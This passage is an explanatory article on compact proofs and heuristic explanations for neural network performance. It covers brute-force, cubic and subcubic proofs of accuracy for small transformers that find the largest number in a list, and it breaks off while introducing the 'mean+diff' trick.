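# Compact proofs of neural network performance and heuristic explanations

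## Networks, explanations and guarantees: the background

A compact proof is a short, checkable computation that guarantees a minimum accuracy for one particular trained neural network. A heuristic explanation has a similar purpose but gives only a best estimate of the network's behaviour, which a later discovery about the network may overturn. Both start from the numbers inside the network, whereas ordinary testing starts from a record of its answers. Both also require a person or an algorithm to first work out what those numbers do. Much of the work on these ideas goes back to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that looks for ways to keep advanced AI systems from acting against their developers' intent.

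How strong a guarantee can we prove about a network by using knowledge of its inner workings, and is a shorter proof a sign of better knowledge? Where proof fails, as ARC expects it to for large networks, can we use a revisable estimate instead?

### What a trained network computes

A neural network is a function that takes a list of numbers, applies a fixed series of multiplications, additions and a few other simple operations, and returns another list of numbers. The architecture determines the order of the operations, and the weights, which number from a handful to trillions, determine what the operations do. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs on example data are mostly right. The weights are then fixed, which makes the network as definite a mathematical object as a polynomial, and anybody who has them can compute the output for any input. But no person chose the weights, so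 having them doesn't by itself explain why the outputs are good.

The simplest common architecture is the multilayer perceptron, or MLP. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of constants (the biases), and applies a nonlinear function to every entry of the result. The usual choice is ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Without a nonlinear function, a stack of layers would be equivalent to a single matrix multiplication plus a bias.

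Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, work through an example small enough to do by hand. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1, two ReLU units, and one output that adds the two units together:

output = max(0, x₁ + x₂) + max(0, x₁ − x₂)

For the input (0.5, 0.5) the units give 1 and 0, so the output is 1.

A classification network outputs one number, called a logit, for each possible answer, and predicts the answer with the largest logit. (Softmax turns logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each one, then dividing each result by their sum.) Accuracy is the probability that the prediction is correct for a randomly drawn input, so it depends on both the network and the input distribution. For example, a network that picks the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63 might err exactly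 when all four are below seven. Its accuracy would be about 99.99% if every list were equally likely, but zero if the lists contained only numbers below seven.

Language models use a different architecture, the transformer. Its input is a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words in a language model and may be plain numbers in a small experiment. The network handles them in three stages:

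- The embedding replaces each token with a vector of learned numbers and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position.
- Attention moves information between positions. For each position the network computes a score against itself and every earlier position, using two weight matrices called query and key. Softmax turns the scores into proportions. The network then mixes the vectors from those positions in those proportions, passes the mixture through two further matrices (value and output), and adds the result to the vector already there.
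- The unembedding multiplies the vector at the last position by one more matrix, which yields a logit for every token in the vocabulary.

Large models stack many layers of attention and put an MLP after each. The transformers in the first compact proofs, by Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, have one layer, one set of attention matrices and no MLP at all. In symbols, with x for the tokens, E and P for the token and position vectors, and d for the length of those vectors, the whole network is

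h = xE + P
logits = last row of [softmax(hQKᵀhᵀ/√d) · hVO + h] · U

where Q, K, V and O are the attention matrices and U is the unembedding. The softmax here ignores later positions.

### Sampling, checking everything, and reasoning from the weights

The usual way to measure accuracy is to run the network on randomly drawn inputs and compute the fraction it gets right. This method is hard to improve on because its typical error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of samples, however large or hard to understand the network is. Ten thousand samples are enough to estimate accuracy to within about one percentage point.

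Rare failures are harder to measure by testing. Suppose a model fails on one input in ten million, and a tester tries a million. The chance that the tester sees no failures is (1 − 10⁻⁷)^1,000,000, or about 90%. A second model, which fails once in 10²⁰ inputs, would almost certainly show no failures either. From a million tests without a failure, the tester can conclude with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about three in a million. But a service that answers a billion requests a day with the first model would see about a hundred failures daily. That volume is realistic. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, by Angell, Singhal and colleagues, starts from the fact that users query models billions of times a day, so even rare worst cases will occur.

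Drawing more samples helps only in proportion to their number, and it may not help at all with the failures that worry safety researchers most. ARC's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* considers catastrophic outputs so improbable that billions of samples might not contain one. Outputs that are rare in testing can become much more likely in use if the input distribution changes, and Wu and Hilton (2024) give this as their motive in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*.

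Running a network on every possible input establishes its performance exactly, but this is feasible only for small problems. There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, lists of four whole numbers between 0 and 63, and a computer can run a small network on all of them. Gross and colleagues chose lists of four because that was the longest length at which they could feasibly check every input. There are more than 10¹⁸ such lists of ten numbers, and around 10⁹⁴ possible prompts of twenty tokens from a vocabulary of fifty thousand.

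The remaining option is to reason from the weights. In the two-input network, the inputs are never negative, so the first unit always passes x₁ + x₂ through unchanged. The second unit contributes x₁ − x₂ when x₁ is the larger input and nothing otherwise. The network therefore computes x₁ + max(x₁, x₂). From this formula we can show, without running the network, that the output never exceeds 2 and that its average over uniformly random inputs is 1/2 + 2/3, or 7/6.

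It is possible to prove a bound on the output without noticing that simplification. Athavale and colleagues apply a standard automatic method that uses only the weights. It encloses all the values a layer can produce in a simple geometric shape, a zonotope, and carries the shape forward layer by layer. The second unit's input can be negative or positive, so the shape has to allow for some error there, and the method concludes that the output lies between 0 and 3. This upper bound is valid but 50% higher than the true maximum. A person who has seen what the weights amount to can prove the exact bound in fewer steps. It is much less clear whether understanding a network brings a similar advantage in networks that people actually use.

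Reasoning from structure can also estimate the probabilities of events too rare to find by sampling. In ARC's *Competing with sampling*, a detector flags an output as catastrophic only if three conditions hold at once, each with probability one in a million. If the three are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating that by direct sampling would take about 10¹⁸ samples, while estimating each condition separately takes around three million in total. This saving depends entirely on independence. If the three conditions always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times the estimate. A proof has to establish independence or allow for the worst case, whereas a heuristic explanation may assume independence until someone points out a connection between the conditions.

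### Interpretability and verification

Mechanistic interpretability tries to reverse engineer a network's weights into an algorithm that a person can follow. A small example is turning "max(0, x₁ + x₂) + max(0, x₁ − x₂)" into "the first input plus the larger of the two". The field's results concern particular networks, because two models with similar training and performance may have learned significantly different weights. Researchers usually test an interpretation by removing or scrambling the parts of the network that should be unimportant according to it and checking whether performance holds up. These experiments provide reasonable evidence, but they don't guarantee anything about inputs that weren't tested.

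For the largest models there is not yet much to test. Paul Christiano, who returned to ARC as executive director in 2026, observes in *returning to arc* that one can generate simple mathematics problems and find that the language model GPT-5.6 solves most of them. No one can predict that success rate from how the model works, and Christiano writes that "all I can do is run it."

Formal verification asks for a mathematical proof that a system satisfies a precise specification. Engineers have long applied it to conventional hardware and software. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes an annual contest in verifying neural networks. A tool receives a network, a property and a time limit, and must either prove the property or find a counterexample. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses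 150, which suggests how seriously verification researchers take false guarantees. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, propagates upper and lower bounds through the network layer by layer and splits the problem into cases when the bounds are too loose. The organisers still call the verification of neural networks an open problem.

A typical contest problem concerns local robustness around one image, within a small distance ε. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) defines a network as locally robust at an input x if its prediction on every input within distance ε of x is the same as its prediction on x. A proof of this can show, for example, that no imperceptible change to one photograph of a stop sign will change the network's prediction, but it does not show that the prediction is right. A hundred such proofs cover only a hundred small neighbourhoods of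 the input space.

A global guarantee concerns all inputs, and there are two different kinds. One is global robustness, which requires that no two nearby inputs anywhere get different answers, usually with an exemption for answers in which the network has low confidence. This is much harder to prove than local robustness. According to Athavale and colleagues, tools for local robustness can handle thousands of neurons, while the best earlier verifier for their version of global robustness could handle 15 ReLU units. Their own tool can handle networks with 500 units, or with six layers of 50.

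Compact proofs aim to bound a network's global performance by showing that its accuracy, averaged over the whole input distribution, is at least some number b. The bound concerns whether answers are correct, not merely stable, and it covers every region of the input space. But a proof that accuracy is at least 95% leaves up to 5% of inputs unaccounted for, without identifying them, so it cannot rule out a one-in-ten-million failure that sampling missed. Ruling that out would require b to exceed 0.9999999. The approach is attractive because of the information it uses to construct the proof. Most earlier verification methods use only the network's architecture to decide how the proof should go, while Gross and colleagues also use an interpretation of what the particular weights have learned.

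### How the two approaches came about

Work on heuristic explanations is older than work on compact proofs. Mathematicians readily estimate quantities they cannot prove anything about by treating events as unrelated unless they know of a relation. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (November 2022), Christiano, Neyman and Xu, all at ARC, asked whether a computer program could do this in a principled way. They suggested machine learning as one application and left the central problem open.

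ARC then funded a project on the stricter standard. Jason Gross led it, and Christiano provided the initial support and research advice. The resulting paper came out in June 2024 and contains proofs about 151 small transformers, each trained to find the largest number in a short list.

ARC, which had funded the work, responded at the same time with *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*. It welcomed the demonstration that shorter proofs explain a network's accuracy better, but called provable guarantees for large networks "unworkable as a long-term goal", because a proof has to allow for every way the parts of a network might interact, including ways that play no role in the network's behaviour. ARC proposed heuristic explanations as the alternative and released a draft by Gabriel Wu that applied one to the same small transformers. Gross and colleagues had already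 conceded much of this in their paper, naming the build-up of small, unexplained errors as a key obstacle and suggesting that future work might relax worst-case guarantees into heuristic ones.

In 2025 ARC adopted a more measurable goal for its side of the programme, which was to estimate a network's average output from its weights at least as accurately as random sampling does with the same amount of computation. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) achieves this for wide MLPs with random weights. Trained networks remain a key challenge, according to the paper.

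## What counts as a proof that a network performs well

A compact proof can guarantee a minimum b for any average score, not only for accuracy. Gross and colleagues write the general template for the theorem as

s̄ = E[f(l, M(t))] ≥ b

where M is the network, t is an input and l is the correct answer for that input. The function f scores the network's output against the correct answer. E averages the scores over a distribution D, which specifies how likely each input is. If f is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, s̄ is the network's accuracy. For a loss, which measures error and should be small, the useful theorem is an upper bound, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, point out.

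### A program and an argument about it

The proof has two parts. One is a program, C, that reads a network's weights and returns a number. The other is a mathematical argument, Q, that C never overstates the score of any network M′ with the given architecture:

C(M′) ≤ the true average score of M′, for every M′

Running C on the particular network M gives b = C(M). Q and the trace, a step-by-step record of that run, together prove that M scores at least b. A sceptic can check the reasoning in Q once and then check the trace line by line.

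In an interview with Filan (2025), *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*, Gross explained that the team wrote C in PyTorch, a standard neural network library, and worked out Q with pen and paper. Both could be written in a proof assistant, a program that checks mathematical arguments. The published paper contains only Q, so a reader has to run C to get the trace.

Q covers every network of the architecture, including badly trained ones, so researchers need to prove it only once and can then run C on each new network. They use what they know about a particular network to design C. If they have noticed that one of its matrices hardly matters, they can write a C that accounts for that matrix with a crude estimate that takes little compute. On a network where the matrix does matter, the same C will return a bound that is low but still valid.

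### A toy example

Suppose a network receives two inputs, x and y, each with 100 possible values, and all 10,000 pairs are equally likely. It computes a number a(x) from x and a number b(y) from y, and its answer is right exactly when a(x) is larger than b(y). Every b value is between 0 and 2. 99 of the a values are at least 3, and the other is 1, which is larger than half of the b values.

Brute force compares all 10,000 pairs. The 99 large a values give 9,900 right answers and the small one gives another 50, for a total of 9,950, so the accuracy is 99.5%.

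In a shorter proof, C processes each of the 200 numbers separately. It finds the largest b value, counts the a values that exceed it, and divides the count by 100, which gives 99%. Q takes two sentences. If a(x) exceeds the largest b value, it exceeds all of them, and the network is right on all 100 pairs that contain x. If it doesn't, C counts all 100 of those pairs as wrong, which cannot overstate the accuracy. This argument doesn't depend on the particular numbers, so C would give a valid bound for any other 200.

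The missing half a percentage point is 50 pairs that the network gets right but C counts as wrong. We could recover them and prove the exact figure of 99.5% by comparing the one small a value with every b value, which would take 100 more comparisons. Designing C largely means deciding where such extra work is worthwhile. Gross told Filan about first choosing a target length for the proof, which limits the computation, and then looking for the division into cases that captures the most variation within that limit.

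### Length and tightness

The length of a proof should include both Q and the trace, but in practice the trace is much longer. It has an entry for every arithmetic operation, while a reasonable Q is much shorter than even the list of the network's weights. Gross and colleagues therefore use the amount of computation needed to run C as the length of the whole proof, and they measure it in two ways.

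The first measure is a count of floating-point operations, which are single additions or multiplications of the numbers computers use for decimals. The team estimated this count by running their code on "phantom" arrays, which have a shape but no contents. The second measure is how fast the amount of computation grows as the model and its inputs get larger. If x and y in the toy example had a million values each, brute force would need a trillion comparisons and the shorter proof about two million.

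Page count would be a less reliable measure, because in some formal systems, such as Martin-Löf type theory, a very short proof can require a very long calculation to check. Gross and colleagues accept any system in which checking time is proportional to the length of the proof. For other systems, they would measure a record of the checking instead.

The length of a proof doesn't include the work of finding it. Researchers may study a network for months, or train a second network to help them analyse it, without making the resulting proof any longer. The same rule applies inside C. Several of the proofs use a singular-value decomposition, which splits a matrix into simpler pieces, and Gross and colleagues count only the work of confirming that the pieces are of the right kind and multiply back to the original matrix. This makes sense if the purpose is to judge an explanation once somebody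 has it. It also means that finding and checking a compact proof can take more work in total than the exhaustive check it replaces.

Tightness is the bound divided by the true accuracy, b/s̄. For the shorter toy proof it is 0.99/0.995, or about 0.995. The division avoids penalizing a proof for the network's mistakes. For example, if a network is right 60% of the time, a proof that guarantees 60% accuracy has a tightness of 1. Tightness is not part of the guarantee, and someone who has only the proof cannot calculate it, because finding the exact true accuracy takes an exhaustive check or an equivalent calculation. Gross and colleagues estimated the true accuracy by sampling when they moved to lists too long for such a check.

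Two trivial proofs give the loosest and tightest possible bounds. In the empty proof, C ignores the weights and returns 0. Accuracy can't be below 0%, so the bound is valid, but its tightness is zero. It takes no computation. In the brute-force proof, C runs the network on every possible input and returns the fraction it gets right. This bound equals the true accuracy by definition, so Q is a single line.

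Proofs between these extremes are easy to construct without understanding the network. Running it on half of the inputs, chosen from those it gets right, proves an accuracy of at least 50%. The bound rises linearly with the number of inputs checked until it reaches the true accuracy. Gross and colleagues use this line as their baseline and ask whether understanding the network's structure can improve on it. It can in the toy example, where the proof that uses the largest b value establishes 99% accuracy with about 200 comparisons. Checking correct pairs one at a time would take 9,900 checks to prove the same bound, and 200 checks would prove an accuracy of only 2%.

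### Why the interpretation cannot simply state the accuracy

In the setup so far, C incorporates whatever the researchers know about a network. *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) makes that knowledge a separate input. Its verifier is a program V that takes the network's weights θ, a description of the task and an interpretation π, and returns a lower bound on accuracy. The interpretation is a string that encodes how the network supposedly works. V must be sound, which means that its output never exceeds the true accuracy, whatever π contains.

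For the toy network, π could be a single number, meant as a ceiling on the b values. The verifier first checks that every b value is at or below the ceiling. If so, it returns the fraction of a values above the ceiling. Otherwise it returns 0. With a ceiling of 2, it returns 99%. A ceiling of 0.5 fails the check because half of the b values are at least 1, so the verifier returns 0. A ceiling of a billion passes the check but is probably higher than every a value, so the result is again 0. Because the verifier checks the ceiling, the bound is correct even when the interpretation is bad, though it may be too low to be useful.

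A verifier that just repeats an accuracy stated in π isn't sound. If π consists of the words "the accuracy is 99.5%", the verifier's output for the toy network is correct, perfectly tight and takes almost no computation, but the verifier would also return 99.5% for a network that is always wrong. It could check the stated number before returning it, but it would then have to calculate the true accuracy, which takes much more computation.

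A cleverer trick is to hard-code the answer in the verifier C, so that it returns 99.5% for one particular set of weights and 0 for any other. This program is quick and sound, but proving it sound requires proving that the network with those weights has an accuracy of at least 99.5%. The long calculation has moved from the trace of C into Q, the proof of soundness, so the proof as a whole is no shorter. The compute needed to run C is a fair measure of proof length only if Q is a short, general argument.

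An honest verifier has to test the interpretation against the weights, and to do so for less than the cost of brute force. The networks that Wu and colleagues studied take two elements of a finite group, such as two ways of shuffling five objects, and output the result of combining them. The verifier works in four steps:

1. It uses π to build an idealised network that works exactly as the interpretation describes.
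2. For each pair of inputs, it finds a lower bound on the idealised network's margin, which is the amount by which the correct answer's logit exceeds every other logit.
3. For each pair, it finds an upper bound on how much the differences between the idealised network and the real one could reduce that margin.
4. It returns the fraction of pairs for which the margin is larger than the possible reduction.

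If the idealised network prefers the right answer by 5 and the real network's deviations can reduce this by at most 3, the real network still prefers the right answer by at least 2. A false interpretation produces an idealised network that is wrong or far from the real one, so the fourth step counts few pairs or none. The second and third steps each take as long as brute force if done naively, so any time saved has to come from structure. For example, if the interpretation implies that the idealised network treats all pairs alike, running it on one pair establishes its margin on every pair.

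*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) follows a similar plan for the loss of a small language model that writes children's stories. It replaces the hand-made interpretation with a crosscoder, a second network trained to reconstruct the first one's internal values at many layers from a single list of features. In simplified form, the loss is the distance between the network's final values and the correct ones. It is at most the distance from the network's values to the reconstruction plus the distance from the reconstruction to the correct values. The verifier can compute the second distance directly, and it bounds the first one layer by layer. This method would avoid writing a new proof by hand for every model, but so far the errors are so large that the bound for the full model is vacuous.

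### Worst cases and typical cases

The usual test of an interpretation is ablation, which removes or scrambles a part of the network that should be unimportant. The result depends on what replaces the part's output. Zero ablation replaces it with zero, mean ablation with its average, and resampling ablation with the part's output on another, randomly chosen input. Gross and colleagues describe a proof as a pessimal ablation, which uses whatever value does the most damage.

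The toy network shows how much the choice can matter. Suppose somebody believes that b(y) is unimportant and replaces it:

| Replacement for b(y) | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 99.5% |
| Zero | 100% |
| Average b value | 99% or 100%, depending on whether the average is below 1 |
| b value of a random other input | about 99.5% |
| Largest b value | 99% |

Zero ablation makes the network look better than it is. Resampling gives the right answer on average, but it wouldn't show whether an unlucky combination of x and y causes errors. The last row, the proof from earlier, is the only replacement here that can never overstate the accuracy, whatever the 200 numbers are.

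Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) develops resampling into a systematic test. The researcher first writes down a hypothesis, which is a simple diagram of the computation the network supposedly performs, with its steps matched to parts of the network. Suppose that under this hypothesis one part only checks whether the first number in the input is greater than 3. Then it should make no difference whether the part's output comes from an input that begins with 5 or one that begins with 8. Causal scrubbing makes every swap of this kind that the hypothesis permits, all at once and at random, working back from the network's output to its inputs. The score is the network's average performance after these swaps.

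Redwood Research tried this on a small transformer that judges whether a string of parentheses is balanced. Two pairs of claims about its mechanism recovered 88% and 84% of performance, and all three claims together recovered 72%, where 100% is the original network's loss and 0% is the loss with randomly shuffled labels. The team concluded that the hypothesis was reasonable but subtly wrong. A proof might well have given no usable bound for an explanation with gaps of that size, so the typical-case test is more informative about unfinished explanations.

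It can also pass a hypothesis that leaves out something important. Redwood Research describes a network that uses a rule of thumb and a second mechanism that suppresses the rule where it doesn't apply. On inputs where the rule does apply, the second mechanism only does harm, so a hypothesis that omits it can seem to account for all of the network's performance while missing other parts that help the network. In a proof, an omission like this cannot raise the bound above the network's true performance, because the verifier has to assume that the omitted mechanism does as much harm as it can. Redwood Research regards interpretations as defeasible, meaning that later arguments can overturn them, and ARC's heuristic explanations are defeasible too.

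A bad result from an intervention such as causal scrubbing is strong evidence against an explanation, while a good result is weaker evidence for it. With proofs, according to Wu and colleagues, a tight bound is strong evidence for the explanation, but a vacuous one shows little. No formal rule governs how to turn an explanation into a verifier, so a vacuous bound may mean that the explanation is wrong or that the person who wrote the verifier was more pessimistic than necessary at some step.

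### Relaxation

Finding the worst case for every input separately would take as long as brute force. A short proof instead replaces the inputs with a smaller or simpler set of stand-ins, which Gross and colleagues call relaxation. Each real input must have a stand-in whose score is no higher than its own, and a good score on a small number of extreme stand-ins must guarantee a good score on all the rest. In the toy proof, the stand-in for every pair (x, y) is x with the largest b value, so the proof checks 100 cases instead of 10,000. Q establishes in advance where the extremes can lie, and C only fills in the network's actual numbers.

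The stand-ins may be inputs that the network could never receive, and this is the main source of looseness. For example, a network might add two internal quantities, y and −y, where y runs from 0 to 10. The sum is always 0. But if we take the worst case of each quantity separately, we get 0 for the first and −10 for the second, so we can conclude only that the sum is at least −10. The two worst cases can't happen together because they require different values of y. The toy proof avoids this problem because a and b depend on different inputs.

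A relaxation that is too loose can make the bound useless. Attention takes a weighted average over positions, which always lies between the lowest and highest values being averaged. A simple relaxation assumes the worst possible weights. For the networks that Gross and colleagues trained to find the largest number in a list, this gives a bound of 0%, because the worst possible weights ignore the largest number, and a network that ignores it can't be relied on to report it. They had to find a narrower set of weights that included all those the network could produce and whose extremes still took little computation to find. Most of the mathematical effort in a compact proof goes into choices like this, and a good interpretation helps by indicating which details can safely be dropped.

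### What the theorem leaves out

Q is an argument about real numbers, which have unlimited precision, but computers round after every operation. The value that C returns may therefore differ from its exact value by some ε, and the network's accuracy when run on a computer may differ from the ideal network's accuracy by some ε′. A complete proof would guarantee only b − ε − ε′. Rounding can change the network's answer when the top outputs are nearly equal, but not when the right answer leads by a wide margin. Gross and colleagues expect that existing methods can bound both errors, but leave this to future work. Wu and colleagues also set rounding aside.

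The choice of D matters more. Suppose that in the toy example the exceptional x, whose a value is 1, turns up half of the time instead of once in a hundred. The true accuracy falls from 99.5% to 75%, and the shorter proof now gives only 50%. C hardly changes, because it handles each x separately and only has to weight the cases differently. Filan objected that anybody worried about rare disasters would care little about average accuracy. Gross replied that one can give the dangerous region more weight, or try to prove that no failures exist, without changing the proof strategy. The bounds might be much worse, however, because a proof designed for one distribution may spend little computation on the inputs that matter under another.

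Nobody can write down the distribution of everything that users will type to a language model, so *Interactions between crosscoder features* uses the training dataset as D. The brute-force proof is then an ordinary evaluation on the whole dataset, with every step of the computation recorded. Even a perfect bound would prove nothing about text outside the dataset.

The template also requires a scoring function f that a computer can evaluate. One line of code can define the largest number in a list, but nobody has formally defined honest advice or a plan that does no harm. Human ratings, or a second network trained to imitate them, could serve as f. The theorem would then guarantee a minimum level of agreement with the raters or the second network, and agreement with their mistakes would count toward it.

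## Proving the accuracy of a transformer that finds the largest number

The first compact proofs concern small transformers that Gross and colleagues trained to find the largest number in a list. Testing these networks on a few thousand random lists would be enough to show that they are accurate, without a proof. The team chose a very simple task because they wanted to answer a basic question: can we reason formally about a trained network's behaviour with less computation than it takes to run the network on every input?

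### The networks

Each list contains four whole numbers from 0 to 63, possibly with repeats, and the right answer is the largest. The network is a one-layer transformer with no MLP, vectors of length 32, and about 8,300 weights. The input encoding represents the 64 numbers as unrelated labels, so the network has to learn from examples that 41 comes between 40 and 42.

Gross and colleagues trained 151 networks that differ only in their random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training. Each training run used 384,000 random lists, less than 2.5% of the 16.8 million possible ones, and took under an hour on one processor. The networks' average accuracy over all possible lists is 99.92%. The researchers then wrote 102 versions of the program C and ran each on every network. They later trained another 604 networks on longer lists, some with numbers up to 127.

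### Three paths from input to output

The network gives its answer at the last position in the list. Because the network has only one layer and no MLP, the logits there are a sum of contributions from separate paths, and we can study each path by multiplying the matrices along it.

- The QK circuit determines how attention is divided among the four numbers. Multiplying the embedding, query and key matrices together gives a table with 64 rows and 64 columns. It contains the attention score for every pairing of a last number with a number elsewhere in the list.
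- The OV circuit determines what a number contributes to the output if it receives attention. Its table also has 64 rows and 64 columns, with a row for each number and a column for each possible answer.
- The direct path bypasses attention and adds a contribution from the last number alone. This gives a third table of the same size.

Two much smaller tables contain the effects of position, which are slight. If we ignore them, the logits for a list t₁, t₂, t₃, t₄ are

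logits = w₁·OV(t₁) + w₂·OV(t₂) + w₃·OV(t₃) + w₄·OV(t₄) + D(t₄)

where OV(t) is the row for t in the OV table, D(t₄) is the row for the last number in the direct table, and the w's are the proportions of attention, which add up to 1. With the position tables included, this is an exact rewriting of the network, and it requires no knowledge of what the network has learned.

### How the networks find the largest number

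In the QK table, scores rise almost linearly with the size of the number receiving attention and hardly depend on the last number in the list. In the network the team examined most closely, the score rises by about 1.22 per unit, so after softmax each extra unit multiplies the attention a number receives by e^1.22, or about 3.4.

For the list (20, 48, 50, 31), the number 50 therefore gets about 3.4² = 11.6 times as much attention as 48. That gives 50 about 92% of the total and 48 about 8%, with almost nothing left for 31 and 20. The largest number gets a smaller share when the others are close to it. If the list contains one 50 and three 49s, the 50 gets only about 53%.

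The OV circuit then copies the number that receives attention. The largest entry in the row for 50 is the one for the answer 50, and the same holds for nearly every other number. The exceptions are the smallest numbers, up to 5 in the closely examined network and up to about 6.6 on average across all 151 networks. These numbers are rarely the largest in a list. Only 1,296 of the 16.8 million lists contain nothing above 5, so a training run would have included about 30 of them.

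The direct path has a small effect, about a twentieth of the typical differences in the OV table. It mostly favours large answers whatever the last number is, which makes sense because the largest of four random numbers is usually large.

### Singular values and rank-one tables

To use the regularity of the QK table in a proof, we need a precise way to say that it is simple. A table has rank one if every entry is a row factor multiplied by a column factor, as in a multiplication table. For example, the table

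2 4 6
3 6 9

has row factors 2 and 3 and column factors 1, 2 and 3. A singular-value decomposition writes any table as a sum of rank-one tables in order of size, and the singular values are their sizes. The table above has only one nonzero singular value. If we change the 9 to 9.1, the table no longer has rank one, but its singular values are about 13.6 and 0.03, so a rank-one table is still a very good approximation.

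The QK table is similar. In the closely examined network, the first singular value is just over 7,440 and the second is just under 15. Across all 151 networks, the first is about 620 times the second on average. As a result, 128 factors, one for each row and column, almost completely describe the table's 4,096 scores. The row factors, which correspond to the last number in the list, are nearly equal. The column factors rise steadily with the size of the number receiving attention.

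Gross told Filan that he thought replacing the QK circuit with its rank-one part would improve the network's performance, so an ordinary ablation would suggest that the rest of the circuit does nothing. But because the rest isn't zero, a proof has to show that it can't change the answers.

### The brute-force proof

Running a network on all 64⁴ lists takes about 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) operations, which Gross said takes around a minute and a half. Because this checks every list, the bound equals the true accuracy, which averages 99.92%.

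### The cubic proof

The next proof is called cubic because its computation grows with the cube of the number of possible tokens. Its key step shows that a small set of unusually simple lists includes the worst cases.

A wrong answer's lead is its logit minus the logit of the right answer. The network is right if every wrong answer has a negative lead. When the largest number in the list, the last number and the wrong answer are fixed, the remaining positions can still hold smaller numbers. Each number raises or lowers the lead in proportion to the attention it gets, so the lead is an attention-weighted average of the numbers' effects, plus a constant from the direct path.

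Suppose there are two free positions. The fixed numbers have a total attention weight of 10 and an average lead of −7, so they contribute −70. A number x has weight 1 and lead 20, while a number y has weight 3 and lead 10. If position makes no difference, the possible averages are:

| Numbers in the free positions | Calculation | Lead |
|---|---|---|
| x and x | (−70 + 20 + 20) / (10 + 1 + 1) | −2.5 |
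| x and y | (−70 + 20 + 30) / (10 + 1 + 3) | −1.4 |
| y and y | (−70 + 30 + 30) / (10 + 3 + 3) | −0.6 |

The mixed list's fraction falls between the other two because its numerator, −20, is the average of −30 and −10, and its denominator, 14, is the average of 12 and 16. A fraction formed this way always lies between the two it came from. So if the network is right on the list with two x's and the list with two y's, it must also be right on the mixed list.

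Gross and colleagues call this property convexity and prove that it also holds when positions have different weights. C therefore only has to examine "pure" lists, which contain at most three distinct numbers: the largest, the last and one other. The attention weights in pure lists come from actual numbers, so examining these lists avoids the 0% bound that results from letting attention go anywhere.

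Order still matters a little, because position slightly affects attention. The team proved that if we rank positions by how much attention they attract, the worst arrangement always keeps the copies of the third number together in that ranking. C therefore needs to check only two arrangements, one with the copies in the positions that attract the most attention and one with them in the positions that attract the least. For the effect of position on the output, C assumes that all the attention falls on the worst position. This is unrealistic but weakens the bound only slightly.

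C can then certify the network's answers on many lists at once. Suppose the last number is 12, the largest number, 40, is in one of the other three positions, and the remaining two positions hold numbers below 40. There are 3 × 40² = 4,800 such lists. C tests 40 pure lists, one for each possible third number from 0 to 39. If the network passes for 0 to 37 but fails for 38 and 39, it is certain to be right whenever the numbers in the remaining two positions are both 37 or less. That covers 3 × 38² = 4,332 lists. C counts the other 468 as wrong, although the network may well get most of them right.

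There are about 179,000 combinations of largest number, last number, third number and number of copies, compared with 16.8 million lists. C computes the five tables once and reuses them, so it needs about 2²⁵ (34 million) operations, or about one four-millionth of the brute-force total. It still gives a bound of 95.3%, whereas checking lists one at a time with that many operations would give a bound near zero.

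According to Gross, the proof needs only the insight that the network gets the right answer by attending to a single number and that everything else is an error term. It doesn't use the fact that attention rises with a number's size, or that the QK table is nearly rank one. C reads all the scores from the table and would work equally well if the scores followed a complicated pattern, as long as the largest number still got most of the attention.

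### Below cubic: grouping the small numbers

With 64 possible tokens, a cubic proof takes little compute. With a vocabulary of 50,000, the cube of the vocabulary size is 125 trillion, while the square is 2.5 billion. The team therefore looked for proofs that avoid checking every combination of three tokens. These subcubic proofs require more detailed knowledge of the model, and the accuracy bounds they establish are much weaker.

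The proof first reduces computation by not testing each third number separately. Attention falls by a factor of 3.4 per unit, so a number well below the largest can have little effect on the output, whatever its row in the OV table contains. The proof picks a gap g and treats all numbers at least g below the largest as one group. If the network is right in the group's worst case, it is right on every list whose smaller numbers all come from the group.

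Typical figures from the closely examined network show why a small gap between the largest number and the others is enough. The row for the largest number usually gives the right answer a lead of at least 7, while the row for another number can favour a wrong answer by about 43. A number one unit below the largest gets about a third as much attention, so its effect is about 13 on the same scale and could outweigh that lead. For a number three units below, the effect is only about 1.1.

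In the earlier example, with 40 as the largest number, a gap of 3 would put the numbers from 0 to 37 in one group. One test could then cover the same 4,332 lists that previously required a separate test for each third number. Any list with a smaller number inside the gap counts as wrong. In the network examined closely, this excludes about 6.9% of all lists.

The best gap is usually between 1 and 5 and depends on the largest number, the last number and how many smaller numbers there are. The team's simple search for the best gaps took longer than the brute-force proof, though they expected it to be easy to speed up. The proof only has to contain a table of the gaps, which C verifies.

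### Separating the worst cases

Grouping the small numbers isn't enough to make the proof subcubic, because some calculations still involve three tokens. For example, the direct path's contribution depends on the last number and the answer, while the largest number's OV contribution depends on that number and the answer. Adding the two for every combination takes 64³ additions. For each answer, a subcubic proof instead finds the worst direct contribution over all last numbers, then adds it to the OV contribution of each possible largest number. This takes a number of steps proportional to 64².

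The proof makes similar separations elsewhere. Within the group of small numbers, it finds the one that draws the most attention away from the largest number and, separately, the one whose OV row pushes the model most toward a wrong answer. These may be different numbers, so the test might combine the attention of 37 with the output of 4, even though no number in any list behaves like that. Carelessly chosen separations reduce the bound to nearly zero.

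The "mean+diff" trick recovers some of what is lost. Suppose we want the minimum of f(x, y) + g(y, z), but can afford to go through only two variables at a time. Let each variable have two possible values:

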